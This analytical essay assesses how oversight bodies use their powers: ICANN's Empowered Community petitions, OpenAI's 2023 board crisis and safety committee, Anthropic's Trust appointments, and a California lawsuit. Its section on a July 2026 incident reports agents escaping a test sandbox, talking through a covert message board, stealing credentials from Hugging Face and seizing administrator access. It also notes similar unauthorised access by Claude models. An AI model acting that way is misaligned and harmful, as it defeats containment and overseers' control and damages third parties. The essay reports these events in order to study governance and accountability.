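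## How ICANN's community powers have been used since 2016

The groups that make up the Empowered Community have seldom tried to use their powers against ICANN's board, which can't take those powers away without their consent. They have approved several changes to the Fundamental Bylaws, but ICANN's published letters show no case in which they rejected a budget, plan or bylaw change, or removed a director. The At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC), which speaks for individual internet users, has twice tried to start a challenge, but no other group joined it either time.

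### What ICANN's letters record

ICANN posts the Empowered Community's letters in yearly lists called *Empowered Community Correspondence*. The lists for 2017, 2019 and 2022 to 2026 (up to September 2026) include 28 board decisions that the groups could have rejected. Twenty-one were budgets and operating plans, two were strategic plans and five were changes to standard bylaws. All 28 took effect, and a group accepted a petition against only one of them.

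The same lists show 38 appointments of directors and no attempt to remove a director or recall the board. The Empowered Community was probably no more active in the years in between. In June 2025, a member of the council that runs the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO) still described ALAC's first petition as an attempt to start up the Empowered Community "for the first time", in the email thread GNSO Council's *Petition for an EC Request Reconsideration* (2025).

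Letting a decision stand takes almost no effort. *Expiration of Rejection Action Petition Support Period* (Wheeler, 2026) shows that ICANN staff draft the letter that ends each rejection period and send it on the representatives' behalf unless one of them objects. This spares volunteers some paperwork, but it also lets a budget pass without any group recording a view on it.

The representatives sometimes check ICANN's procedure. In September 2019 Stephen Deerhake, who represented the Country Code Names Supporting Organization (ccNSO), told ICANN that its notice of two bylaw changes was defective and that the Empowered Community Administration couldn't accept it. ICANN replied that the notice remained in effect and that it would clarify the timing (Eisner, 2019, *Secretary's Notice to Empowered Community*). No group then petitioned against either change.

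### Five approvals and one proposal that never arrived

The lists show five approvals of Fundamental Bylaw changes, each of which needed three groups in favour.

| Date | Subject of the change | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2017 | A new board committee to handle requests for reconsideration | All five groups in favour |
| 28 November 2019 | Membership of the team that reviews the IANA naming functions | All five in favour |
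| 17 November 2023 | Those reviews, and the process for separating the naming functions from their current operator | All five in favour |
| 9 January 2025 | ICANN's accountability mechanisms | At least four in favour (ALAC, ccNSO, GAC and GNSO) |
| 3 July 2026 | Those reviews again, and the committee that represents the naming functions' customers | Four in favour, with the GAC abstaining |

Deerhake reported in *Empowered Community Approval Notice for Board Resolution 2017.05.18.04* that the 2017 vote was unanimous. For January 2025, ICANN lists approval letters from four groups and none from the Address Supporting Organization (ASO). It lists no objections to any of the five changes.

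These votes show that five very different groups can each reach a decision within the deadline. They provide little evidence of what happens in a conflict, because hardly anyone opposed the changes the board had proposed. The trade news site Domain Incite called the 2017 approval largely symbolic.

The power to withhold consent may matter more for changes that the board never submits for approval. Domain Incite's *GNSO mulls lawyering up over auction fund dispute* appears alongside an account of one such case. Companies applying to run new domain endings can promise to restrict what appears on websites using those endings. ICANN's board wanted to be able to enforce such promises but believed it first needed to change the bylaws, which bar ICANN from policing content.

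ICANN asked the groups for their views, and only ALAC supported an amendment. The GNSO was split, with registries and registrars firmly opposed. The governments in the GAC seemed undecided. The ASO and the ccNSO replied that generic domain endings were outside their remit. ICANN's chair, Tripti Sinha, asked them to reconsider, but they declined.

ICANN's lists from 2022 to September 2026 show no amendment of this kind reaching the groups. The board may have had other reasons for not proceeding, but it had asked for support and could see it was two votes short.

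### The 2025 petition over a delayed review

ICANN's bylaws require a team drawn from the community to review the organisation's accountability and transparency every five years. The third review began at the end of 2018 and finished in 2020. *ICANN's mighty overlord flexes on transparency* (Murphy, 2025) reports that the board had already delayed the fourth review by a year, and in May 2025 delayed it again without setting a new date. The board instead asked the chief executive to begin designing a better system of reviews.

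The board made this decision because volunteers were spending much of their time on overlapping reviews and ICANN had not finished carrying out the recommendations of the third review. But the decision also postponed an examination of ICANN's own conduct, and by then ICANN was no longer following the timetable in its bylaws.

On 19 June 2025 ALAC became the first group to petition for a community reconsideration request, which would have asked ICANN to look again at the decision. ALAC accused the board of usurping the community's role. NRO's *Community Reconsideration Petition from ALAC to the Empowered Community Administration* (2025) gives 10 July as the deadline for support. Support from one more group would have taken the petition to a community forum.

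On 25 June 2025, almost nine years after the Empowered Community came into being, the ccNSO's council admitted that it had no procedure for a petition of this type and adopted one (ccNSO, *ALAC Community Reconsideration Petition*, 2025).

The GNSO Council discussed the petition by email. One member described it as a first attempt to start up the Empowered Community, which he thought excessive for a "workflow issue". The GNSO's noncommercial users told the council they would not support the petition and would rather ask the board to amend the bylaws. The council's next ordinary meeting was scheduled only hours before the deadline. Its chair, Greg DiBiase, suggested holding a special meeting only if other parts of the GNSO backed ALAC.

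No group came forward, and the Empowered Community Administration ended the process on 11 July.

ALAC later wrote, wrongly in the ccNSO's case, that the other groups had "summarily dismissed" this petition "without explanation". In *Decision whether to support ALAC Community Reconsideration Request*, Reynoso (2025) gave ALAC's chair, Jonathan Zuck, the ccNSO council's reasons on 9 July, although the bylaws didn't require her to.

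Reynoso, who chaired the council, agreed that the reviews were in trouble. ICANN took so long over each review that the next often started before anyone had dealt with the results of the last. She argued that starting another would make this worse, and that the community should first examine the number, purpose and workload of all the reviews. She also thanked ALAC for using its right to petition.

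ALAC has a better case against the other three groups, because ICANN's 2025 list contains no reply from the ASO, the GAC or the GNSO. Anyone who followed the GNSO's mailing list could learn why some of its members were unconvinced, but this wasn't a reply from the GNSO itself.

### The 2026 petition against a bylaw change

The board next tried to bring the bylaws into line with the delay. On 3 May 2026 it approved a standard bylaw change, Article 27.6, to pause the obligation to start three kinds of review while a community group worked on reforming the whole review system, an exercise known as the Review of Reviews. The three kinds of review cover ICANN's accountability, the security and stability of the domain name system, and the directory of who has registered which names.

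ALAC had objected during the public consultation, which ran from February to April. It now petitioned the other groups to reject the change. ALAC's *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026) made several arguments:

- The pause could last 24 months, with a further 90 days before the next accountability review had to begin. If that review took a year, its recommendations might not arrive until September 2029, more than nine years after the previous report.
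- The board was changing the rules only after ICANN had already missed its deadlines, which would weaken confidence in ICANN's other commitments.
- ICANN had still not properly carried out recommendations from a review completed in 2018.
- ICANN was giving too much of its attention to new domain endings, which it expected to bring in substantial revenue, at the expense of the reviews.

The charge about revenue bears most directly on whether money can pull an organisation away from its duties. The application fees brought ICANN large sums in 2026, but ALAC offered no document or figure connecting them to the delay. CADE's *ICANN Board approves funding changes and review reform measures* attributes the pause to overlapping reviews, volunteers' workload and slow progress with earlier recommendations.

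The ccNSO, which has no obvious stake in the revenue from new generic endings, had raised much the same problems in a letter to the board in April 2025. ALAC may well be right that the new endings took up staff time that the reviews needed, but its petition doesn't show that ICANN delayed the reviews for the money.

ALAC signed and delivered its petition on 1 June, the day it was due. ICANN's staff had originally told the groups that petitions were due by 31 May, and corrected the date with two days to go.

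In *ALAC's Rejection Action Permission*, Zuck (2026) invited the other groups to join by 8 June. He worried about the precedent and suggested that "remaining in breach is better than sidestepping the bylaws in this way".

His remark also points to a limit on the veto. If the groups had rejected Article 27.6, the old timetable would have stayed in the bylaws and ICANN would still have been breaking it, but the board would not have had to start a review. To force it to start one, the groups would probably have needed to bring an independent review against ICANN.

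The ccNSO's council met on 7 June and decided not to support the petition, according to Margolis, ALAC's liaison to the ccNSO. The ASO asked internet address users in all five world regions for their opinions, and also declined because none wrote in favour of the petition (ASO, 2026). ICANN's list shows no reply from the GNSO or the GAC. The process ended automatically when the deadline passed, and the bylaw change stood.

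A month later, ALAC and three of the groups that had not supported its petition approved the board's Fundamental Bylaw changes. The dispute over the reviews evidently didn't turn into a general campaign against the board.

### The attempt to sell the .org registry

The most valuable transaction the groups have tried to look into fell outside their listed powers. In November 2019 the Internet Society, a nonprofit, agreed to sell Public Interest Registry, which runs the .org domain, to the investment firm Ethos Capital for $1.135 billion. Many charities use .org addresses, and critics feared a profit-seeking owner would raise prices. Under its contract with the registry, ICANN had to decide whether to consent to the change of control.

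In a letter that ICANN's list dates to 27 December 2019, the ASO asked to see any records that would help explain how ICANN would make this decision. The ASO wanted to know whether it might need to use its community powers. Domain Incite's *ICANN refuses to release more info on .org deal* describes this as the first known use of the right of inspection.

The ASO was a surprising group to ask, because it deals with internet addresses rather than domain names. But that may have helped, because ICANN could more easily have accused the other four groups of commercial or political motives.

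ICANN's general counsel, John Jeffrey, refused anyway. He replied that the right covers only ICANN's accounts and the minutes of its board, which contained nothing about the sale. He considered the rest of the request too broad and invited the ASO to submit a narrower one. Domain Incite wrote that the ASO's special right seemed in many ways weaker than the disclosure policy open to everyone.

Even with the documents, the groups could not have vetoed the decision, because they have no veto over contracts. Short of removing directors, their strongest option was probably an independent review, which Domain Incite thought might delay the sale by a year or two. But three groups would have had to agree to it and show that ICANN was breaking its own rules. ALAC instead sent the board ordinary advice, which included limiting price increases and reserving seats for nonprofits on the registry's board.

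California's attorney general, who oversees the state's nonprofits, had more influence. Xavier Becerra, who then held the office, asked ICANN for information about the sale in January 2020, and ICANN announced that it was cooperating. On 15 April he wrote to ICANN urging it to refuse consent.

ICANN's board refused to approve the sale on 30 April 2020. It objected to replacing a nonprofit owner with one that had to serve investors, and to the $360 million of debt that the sale would place on the registry. Nonprofits and members of the US Congress had also opposed the sale, so it's hard to say how much Becerra's letter influenced the decision. But he could investigate ICANN or take it to court without persuading anyone else, while the groups had no comparable threat they could carry out quickly. The California attorney general's office, which Becerra led in 2020, later negotiated the conditions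 for OpenAI's restructuring.

### Do unused powers deter, or are they unusable?

The groups' vetoes may have gone unused because the board avoids provoking them, or because the board's opponents can't assemble enough votes. BTW Media rightly argues that ICANN's record can't establish either explanation for every case, but the record does suggest that the explanation differs from one power to another.

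The argument that the community's powers deter the board is strongest where the board needs the community's consent, because abstentions then make approval harder to get, as they did over content policing. If the ASO and the ccNSO abstain in a dispute about generic domain endings, any one of the other three groups can block a Fundamental Bylaw change.

The same two abstentions would block a budget veto. A board planning to spend money on generic domain endings could reasonably expect them, although the ASO's request about .org shows that a group will sometimes act outside its usual subject.

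The evidence from a dispute over ICANN's grant programme is mixed. ICANN holds more than $200 million from auctions of domain endings and awards some of it as grants. It wanted to stop unsuccessful applicants from challenging its decisions through reconsideration or independent review. The community had recommended a narrow bylaw amendment to do this, but the board instead put a clause in the programme's terms and, after protests, drafted a much broader amendment.

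Registries and registrars objected that the draft would let working groups close off ICANN's accountability mechanisms, according to Domain Incite's *Community revolts over ICANN's auction proceeds power grab*. The GNSO Council discussed asking the Empowered Community to start an independent review. One participant, Jeff Neuman, warned of "years of litigation". Domain Incite thought the groups were far from meeting the conditions for a case.

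The groups approved the amendment on accountability mechanisms in January 2025, after this dispute. The board may have narrowed its draft because it needed their votes, in which case their power to refuse consent had a considerable effect even though no group used it. If the public comments persuaded the board instead, it might have made the same change before the groups gained that power in 2016.

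The main evidence for disuse is how unprepared the groups were. A board has little reason to fear a petition if one of the five groups doesn't yet have a way to consider it. The GNSO Council member's reaction to ALAC's petition also suggests that some participants see the powers as too drastic for ordinary disagreements, even when the request is only for the board to reconsider. The ccNSO has since fixed its procedure, and in 2026 it reached a decision within a week.

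ALAC's failures are weaker evidence that the thresholds are too high. Neither petition reached the final vote, which requires support from three or four groups, so a lower threshold at that stage would not have changed either result. ALAC needed only one other group to support it, and the ccNSO declined because it disagreed with ALAC about the remedy.

If one group had been able to call a forum by itself, ALAC could have questioned the board in public before the other groups made up their minds. There seems to be little risk that groups would use such a rule to waste everyone's time with hopeless petitions, which is the usual objection, since there have been two known petitions in ten years.

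Comparing the board's drafts with its final decisions would give better evidence of whether the powers deter the board. If they do, it should concede more when a proposal draws objections from enough groups to block it than when a contract, which the groups can't block, draws objections from as many. It should also concede more than it did before 2016. Important proposals attract more objections and more attention from the board whether or not the groups can block them, so the test would have to compare decisions of similar importance. Board papers that discuss how the groups were likely to vote would be more direct evidence.

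ICANN's lists also omit petitions that individuals submitted and a group rejected. BTW Media proposes that each group publish a yearly account of the petitions it received and why it accepted or refused them. Many refusals would suggest that people want to use the powers but are stopped at the petition stage, while very few petitions would suggest satisfaction or indifference.

The clearest test of the community's veto over ICANN's budget would be an item that four groups had formally opposed before the board voted. If the board kept the item and the groups let the budget pass, it would be hard to still believe that the veto constrains the board. If the board dropped it, the next question would be whether equally broad opposition had ever made the board drop a contract.

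## How outside powers have been used at OpenAI and Anthropic

ICANN's letters show no attempt to remove any director, but OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Four days later it agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

### The November 2023 crisis, day by day

OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the business. Investors had no vote on who sat on the board, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat. Three of the six members worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman (the president and board chair) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist). The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were outsiders. Removing Altman required four votes, which came from Sutskever and the three outsiders.

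On **Friday 17 November**, the board announced that Altman was leaving because he had not been candid with it. It made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair. Brockman resigned that day, and several senior researchers followed him. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

On Saturday 18 November, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the board had not acted in response to wrongdoing or a problem with finances, safety or security. Investors began pressing for Altman's return. They couldn't outvote the board, but the investment firm Thrive Capital had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares, and that deal was now in doubt.

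On **Sunday 19 November**, Altman came to the office to negotiate, but the talks failed. Late that night the board replaced Murati as interim chief executive with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.

On **Monday 20 November**, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI research team at Microsoft. OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to join them unless the whole board resigned and Altman came back. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Murati. Sutskever also signed. He had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier and now said he regretted his part in it. According to the letter, the board had told senior staff that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

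Late on **Tuesday 21 November**, OpenAI announced a deal for Altman to return as chief executive under a new board of Bret Taylor, the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman didn't regain his board seat until March 2024.

### What the review found and what people still dispute

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings but not the full report. The best-known finding, reported by Stokel-Walker, is that a breakdown in trust led to Altman's dismissal, rather than concerns about AI safety. According to the summary, the old directors had acted within their broad discretion, although Altman's conduct had not required them to dismiss him. They had acted quickly, without making a full inquiry, warning important stakeholders or letting Altman respond, and had not expected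 to destabilise the company.

People still dispute whether Altman misled the board, and about what. In a May 2024 podcast interview, Toner said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said Altman had concealed his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund and had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Taylor replied that the review had found the board did not remove Altman over safety concerns.

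These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A board that finds that its chief executive gave it wrong information about safety might well stop trusting him, and lawyers could fairly call that a breakdown in trust. Without the full report, outsiders can't tell how much of the breakdown concerned safety.

### Why a lawful dismissal failed

The OpenAI board's legal power to remove Altman worked. He stopped being chief executive as soon as the board voted, and no court reversed the decision. The board backed down because it couldn't run the company afterwards.

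The board had not prepared reasons for removing Altman that it was willing to give. Employees who cared about safety might have supported the directors if they could have pointed to a dangerous decision. But Lightcap had told staff that safety was not the issue, and Shear wrote publicly that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The board also had no reliable successor. Murati was working for Altman's return within two days, and Shear arrived with no allies at the company.

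The staff's threat was especially hard to resist because they could also leave together for Microsoft, which was rich and already had rights to use much of OpenAI's technology. If the directors had held firm, much of OpenAI's work would probably have continued inside Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no power. So by Monday, even a director who cared only about the mission had a good reason to back down.

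Better preparation might have helped, but it would also have risked alerting Altman. Toner said the board acted in secret because Altman would have done everything he could to undermine it if he had suspected what was coming. A board that consults employees, lines up a successor and warns its main investor is likely to be found out. OpenAI's board could at least have written down its evidence and decided how much to publish.

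The old board also had few milder options. Today the Safety and Security Committee can hold back a single model instead.

### The safety committee's known delays

The committee has used this power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, that there were two times when "we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's requests for more data had also delayed releases on many other occasions, and that the company had not pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain (2026).

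This is better evidence than anything in ICANN's record, because the committee delayed products and the company accepted the delays. But it isn't public which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. It also isn't known whether the two formal requests came before or after the October 2025 restructuring.

The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it asked for little. Another week of tests on a model that isn't quite ready does a company almost no harm. A six-month delay to a model that a competitor has already matched would test whether the committee's power is credible, but the committee isn't known to have imposed a delay like that or to have permanently stopped a release.

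### The July 2026 break-in

OpenAI's most serious known safety failure since the restructuring happened during testing, not a release. In July 2026, two models escaped from a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, while OpenAI was measuring their hacking abilities. One was GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was an internal research model. Both were running as agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it had switched off some safeguards so that the tests would show the models' full abilities.

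Not For Private Gain assembled a timeline from OpenAI's disclosures and news reports:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents that were supposed to be isolated began communicating through an improvised message board. A team at OpenAI noticed the messages that month but did not grasp their significance. |
| 27 June | Staff linked suspicious activity to the cybersecurity tests and advised that stopping the tests "was not required". |
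| 4 July | Agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which also wiped the message board. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests. Agents soon found another way to communicate. |
| Mid-July | About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over a weekend. They stole credentials and copied private code. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI had not yet realised that its own models were responsible. |
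| 21 July | OpenAI announced that they were. |

The agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read its models' reasoning had not been running on these tests. In its technical report, OpenAI argues that the guardrails it uses in its products would have recognised the attack as unsafe.

The committee's power to halt releases was no use here, but its broader authority over the company's safety practices applied, because it covers developing models as well as deploying them. The committee could have asked in May how OpenAI isolated its tests, or required monitoring before they resumed on 7 July. But its members would have needed to know about the earlier incidents, and Not For Private Gain could not find out whether anyone had told them.

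Afterwards, OpenAI announced that the committee would oversee its investigation. In September, Not For Private Gain was still asking what the committee had done in response. The group doubted that part-time directors with no known staff of their own could supervise such a technical inquiry.

The investigation led to conflict. Three former employees published a letter in October contesting allegations about why OpenAI had fired them, and the company answered with an internal memo and a public statement. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes those fired as safety staff involved in the Hugging Face investigation. The dispute is little evidence about the committee if OpenAI had good reasons to fire them, but if they had raised unwelcome findings, the committee may have lost some of the people best able to tell it what had gone wrong.

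In August, OpenAI decided that its forthcoming Astra models might have reached the highest risk level for hacking, and it paused many training and testing jobs until it could move them to more secure systems. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the state's complaint describes a second pause from 25 September to 1 October, in the training of the most capable models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors all internal use of its models that involves tools.

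These pauses show that the company will give something up after a public failure. It is unclear whether the committee asked for any of them. If the executives had already decided to pause, the pauses did not test the committee's power.

### Alleged breaches of the restructuring agreements

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain assessed 20 of OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general. It judged that the company was keeping five and presumably keeping another eight. It rated three "potentially noncompliant", one partly met and one uncertain. The other two had deadlines that had not yet passed. It did not declare any commitment definitely broken.

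| Commitment | Not For Private Gain's concern |
|---|---|
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | The break-in and other incidents suggest that OpenAI may not be putting safety first |
| The company gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs | No known staff for overseeing the company, and no chief executive |
| Most of the company's directors are independent | Most have business ties to OpenAI or its market |
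| OpenAI limits risks to teenagers and others | It has added protections, but Florida's attorney general and others consider them inadequate |
| Committees of independent directors handle audit, pay and nominations | No public confirmation that the committees exist |

The concern about staff has the best support. OpenAI's agreement to provide staff to the Foundation is private, so the Foundation could have staff that nobody has announced. But Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". This description is surprising because the agreements give the nonprofit's committee the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release.

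The concern about the mission is harder to prove. Running a test without adequate monitoring may show that staff were careless or underestimated the models. To establish a breach, an official would have to show that OpenAI's directors made the relevant decisions and considered stockholders' profits in doing so. The directors may never have discussed the July tests.

OpenAI had promised to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached the "Critical" level, but it classified Astra's hacking abilities as Critical without having done so. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI was improvising the safeguards. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework and slow some training in the meantime.

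In May 2026, OpenAI had also published a narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it fails to follow the framework it publishes under that law. The narrower document leaves out the promise to stop developing a model that reaches a Critical level. It also applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released to outsiders, while the older framework also covers internal use, such as the test in which the July break-in began.

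OpenAI has disputed some of these criticisms. In February 2026 it rejected a watchdog's claim that releasing GPT-5.3-Codex had violated the state's AI safety law. In July the Foundation used its appointment power to put the chief executives of two customers, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, on both boards. OpenAI announced the appointments on the same day that it admitted its models had attacked Hugging Face. Paul Christiano's appointment to the Foundation's board later in September met, at least in substance, the requirement for a second director who does not sit on the company's board.

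### California's lawsuit of November 2026

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, negotiated the restructuring agreement with OpenAI. On 16 November 2026 he sued the company and the Foundation over the break-in, but his case doesn't depend on that agreement. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, and Bonta could use either ground against a company with no nonprofit parent.

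He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. He says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also alleges attacks on other targets, including foreign government health databases.

He had practical reasons to choose these grounds. To enforce the mission rule, he would have to prove what OpenAI's directors took into account. A nuisance claim concerns the danger to the public, regardless of what the directors were thinking, and a claim about misleading statements can use the company's own promises as evidence. His consumer protection case uses the Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy that the Foundation's committee was supposed to oversee. Headwaters Wire reports that he accuses OpenAI of failing to provide the continuous monitoring the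 framework describes.

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. Counting each person who was misled could produce a far larger sum, but the court order is probably the more serious threat.

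OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the reports and safeguards that followed the break-in and said OpenAI had shared information constructively with Bonta's office.

Bonta, however, accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). The restructuring agreement also provides for regular meetings between OpenAI's leaders and his office. If his account is accurate, those meetings have not given him what he needs, and the informal oversight that Not For Private Gain had hoped for is weaker than it looked.

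He treats the Foundation as part of the problem and refers to it and the company together as "OpenAI", though this doesn't prevent him from enforcing the agreement separately. According to the Economic Security Project, a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI has asked him to examine whether the Foundation is keeping its commitments and overseeing the company independently.

### Whom Anthropic's Trust has appointed

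Anthropic's trustees have never had a public confrontation with the company, so their record consists mostly of appointments.

| Director | Joined the board | Elected by | Position in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps, co-founder of the software company Confluent | May 2024 | The Trust | Resigned in May 2026 |
| Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 | The Trust | On the board |
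| Chris Liddell, former White House official | February 2026 | Apparently the Trust | On the board |
| Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of Novartis | Spring 2026 | The Trust | On the board |

Anthropic's announcement of Liddell's appointment did not name the Trust, but because other stockholders had filled the remaining seats, loops concluded that the Trust must have chosen him. Dario and Daniela Amodei held the two seats elected by common stockholders, and Yasmin Razavi held the investors' seat.

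The trustees took about eight months after Anthropic announced the Trust to fill their first board seat, and another year to fill the second, with Hastings. It isn't clear whether they could have elected him sooner. They reached a majority of the board when Narasimhan joined, as Anthropic announced at the time. This was within the four years Anthropic had promised.

The trustees' directors soon lost their majority on the board. Kreps resigned in May 2026, presumably because of a conflict of interest, and the trustees had not replaced him by early October, so their directors held only three of the six occupied seats. During those months Anthropic was preparing its listing and the founders' Class F share. Charter changes normally start with the board, so the trustees left a seat empty while the board was considering a major change to Anthropic's governance. Their three directors may have supported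 the new structure anyway.

None of the departures from the board is known to have been a removal by the Trust.

### Changes among the trustees

Only one of the Trust's first five trustees, Neil "Buddy" Shah, is still there. Jason Matheny, who runs the research organisation RAND, left in December 2023. Christiano, now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, left in April 2024 for a government job. Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson finished their terms in January 2026. Both praised Anthropic's leaders in an announcement by Anthropic (2026), which also credited the two trustees with helping to appoint Kreps and Hastings. People tend to be polite in such statements, so their praise is weak evidence about how the Trust worked.

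The trustees have also been slow to fill their own vacancies. Richard Fontaine joined in 2025, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar in January 2026, Ben Bernanke in July and Christopher Stubbs in October. Based on these dates, the Trust appears to have had at least one of its five seats empty ever since Matheny left, and at times two.

Cuéllar's departure raises a more serious question about trustees' independence. He left in August 2026, after seven months as a trustee, to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no evidence that the prospect of a job influenced anything he did as a trustee, and his experience as a judge and head of a think tank suited the new role. But trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, and a trustee who hopes to work there has one, even without owning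 shares. Future trustees who consider opposing the executives will also know that a former trustee now works for those executives.

### The February 2026 change to Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes how the company handles dangerous models. Earlier versions committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause on its own. Mowshowitz read its October filing as taking the same position, that it would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

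This is the closest thing in the Trust's record to a decision that set safety against revenue. The policy required the board to approve changes and consult the Trust, but not to get the trustees' consent. The directors the trustees had chosen probably didn't have a majority on the board yet. It is unclear what the trustees advised.

The trustees gained a majority within months. They could have used it to press for the old promise, and they could have replaced directors who had supported the change. Anthropic didn't restore the promise, and Hastings, whom the Trust had appointed in 2025, was still on the board in October. This suggests that the trustees either accepted the change or did not object strongly enough to fight it.

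Accepting the change was defensible if the trustees shared the founders' belief that Anthropic has to stay competitive to influence safety. But executives who mainly wanted to protect revenue would have wanted the same change, so the outcome is weak evidence of how independently the trustees reached their view.

### What a silent record can show

ICANN publishes the Empowered Community's letters, so the absence of vetoes in that record is evidence that none have occurred. Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's safety committee do most of their work in private. No intervention by the committee since the restructuring was publicly known until Kolter disclosed two formal requests in his testimony. The public learned of them only because Musk sued. No trustee has given comparable testimony, so the Trust may also have intervened without the public knowing.

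Public silence is some evidence that an overseer is passive, but its strength depends on how often an active overseer would act publicly. Suppose an outsider initially thinks a group of trustees is equally likely to be active or passive. Suppose also that passive trustees never act publicly, while active ones settle most matters privately and have a 10 percent chance of acting publicly in an ordinary year. After three years without public action, the probability that the trustees are active falls only from 50 percent to about 42 percent.

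Suppose a serious incident occurs, and active trustees would respond publicly half the time. If these trustees say nothing, the probability that they are active drops to about 27 percent. The figures are invented, but they show why silence after a crisis is stronger evidence of inactivity than silence in a quiet year.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases. Not For Private Gain considered these less serious than OpenAI's break-in the same year and traced them to errors in how an outside vendor had set up the tests. Anthropic planned an independent review by the evaluation group METR. It isn't known what part, if any, the trustees played in the response.

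California's suit may provide some of the missing information about OpenAI. The Foundation is a defendant, so if the case goes ahead, Bonta can ask for the safety committee's minutes and question its members about what they knew before the tests resumed on 7 July.
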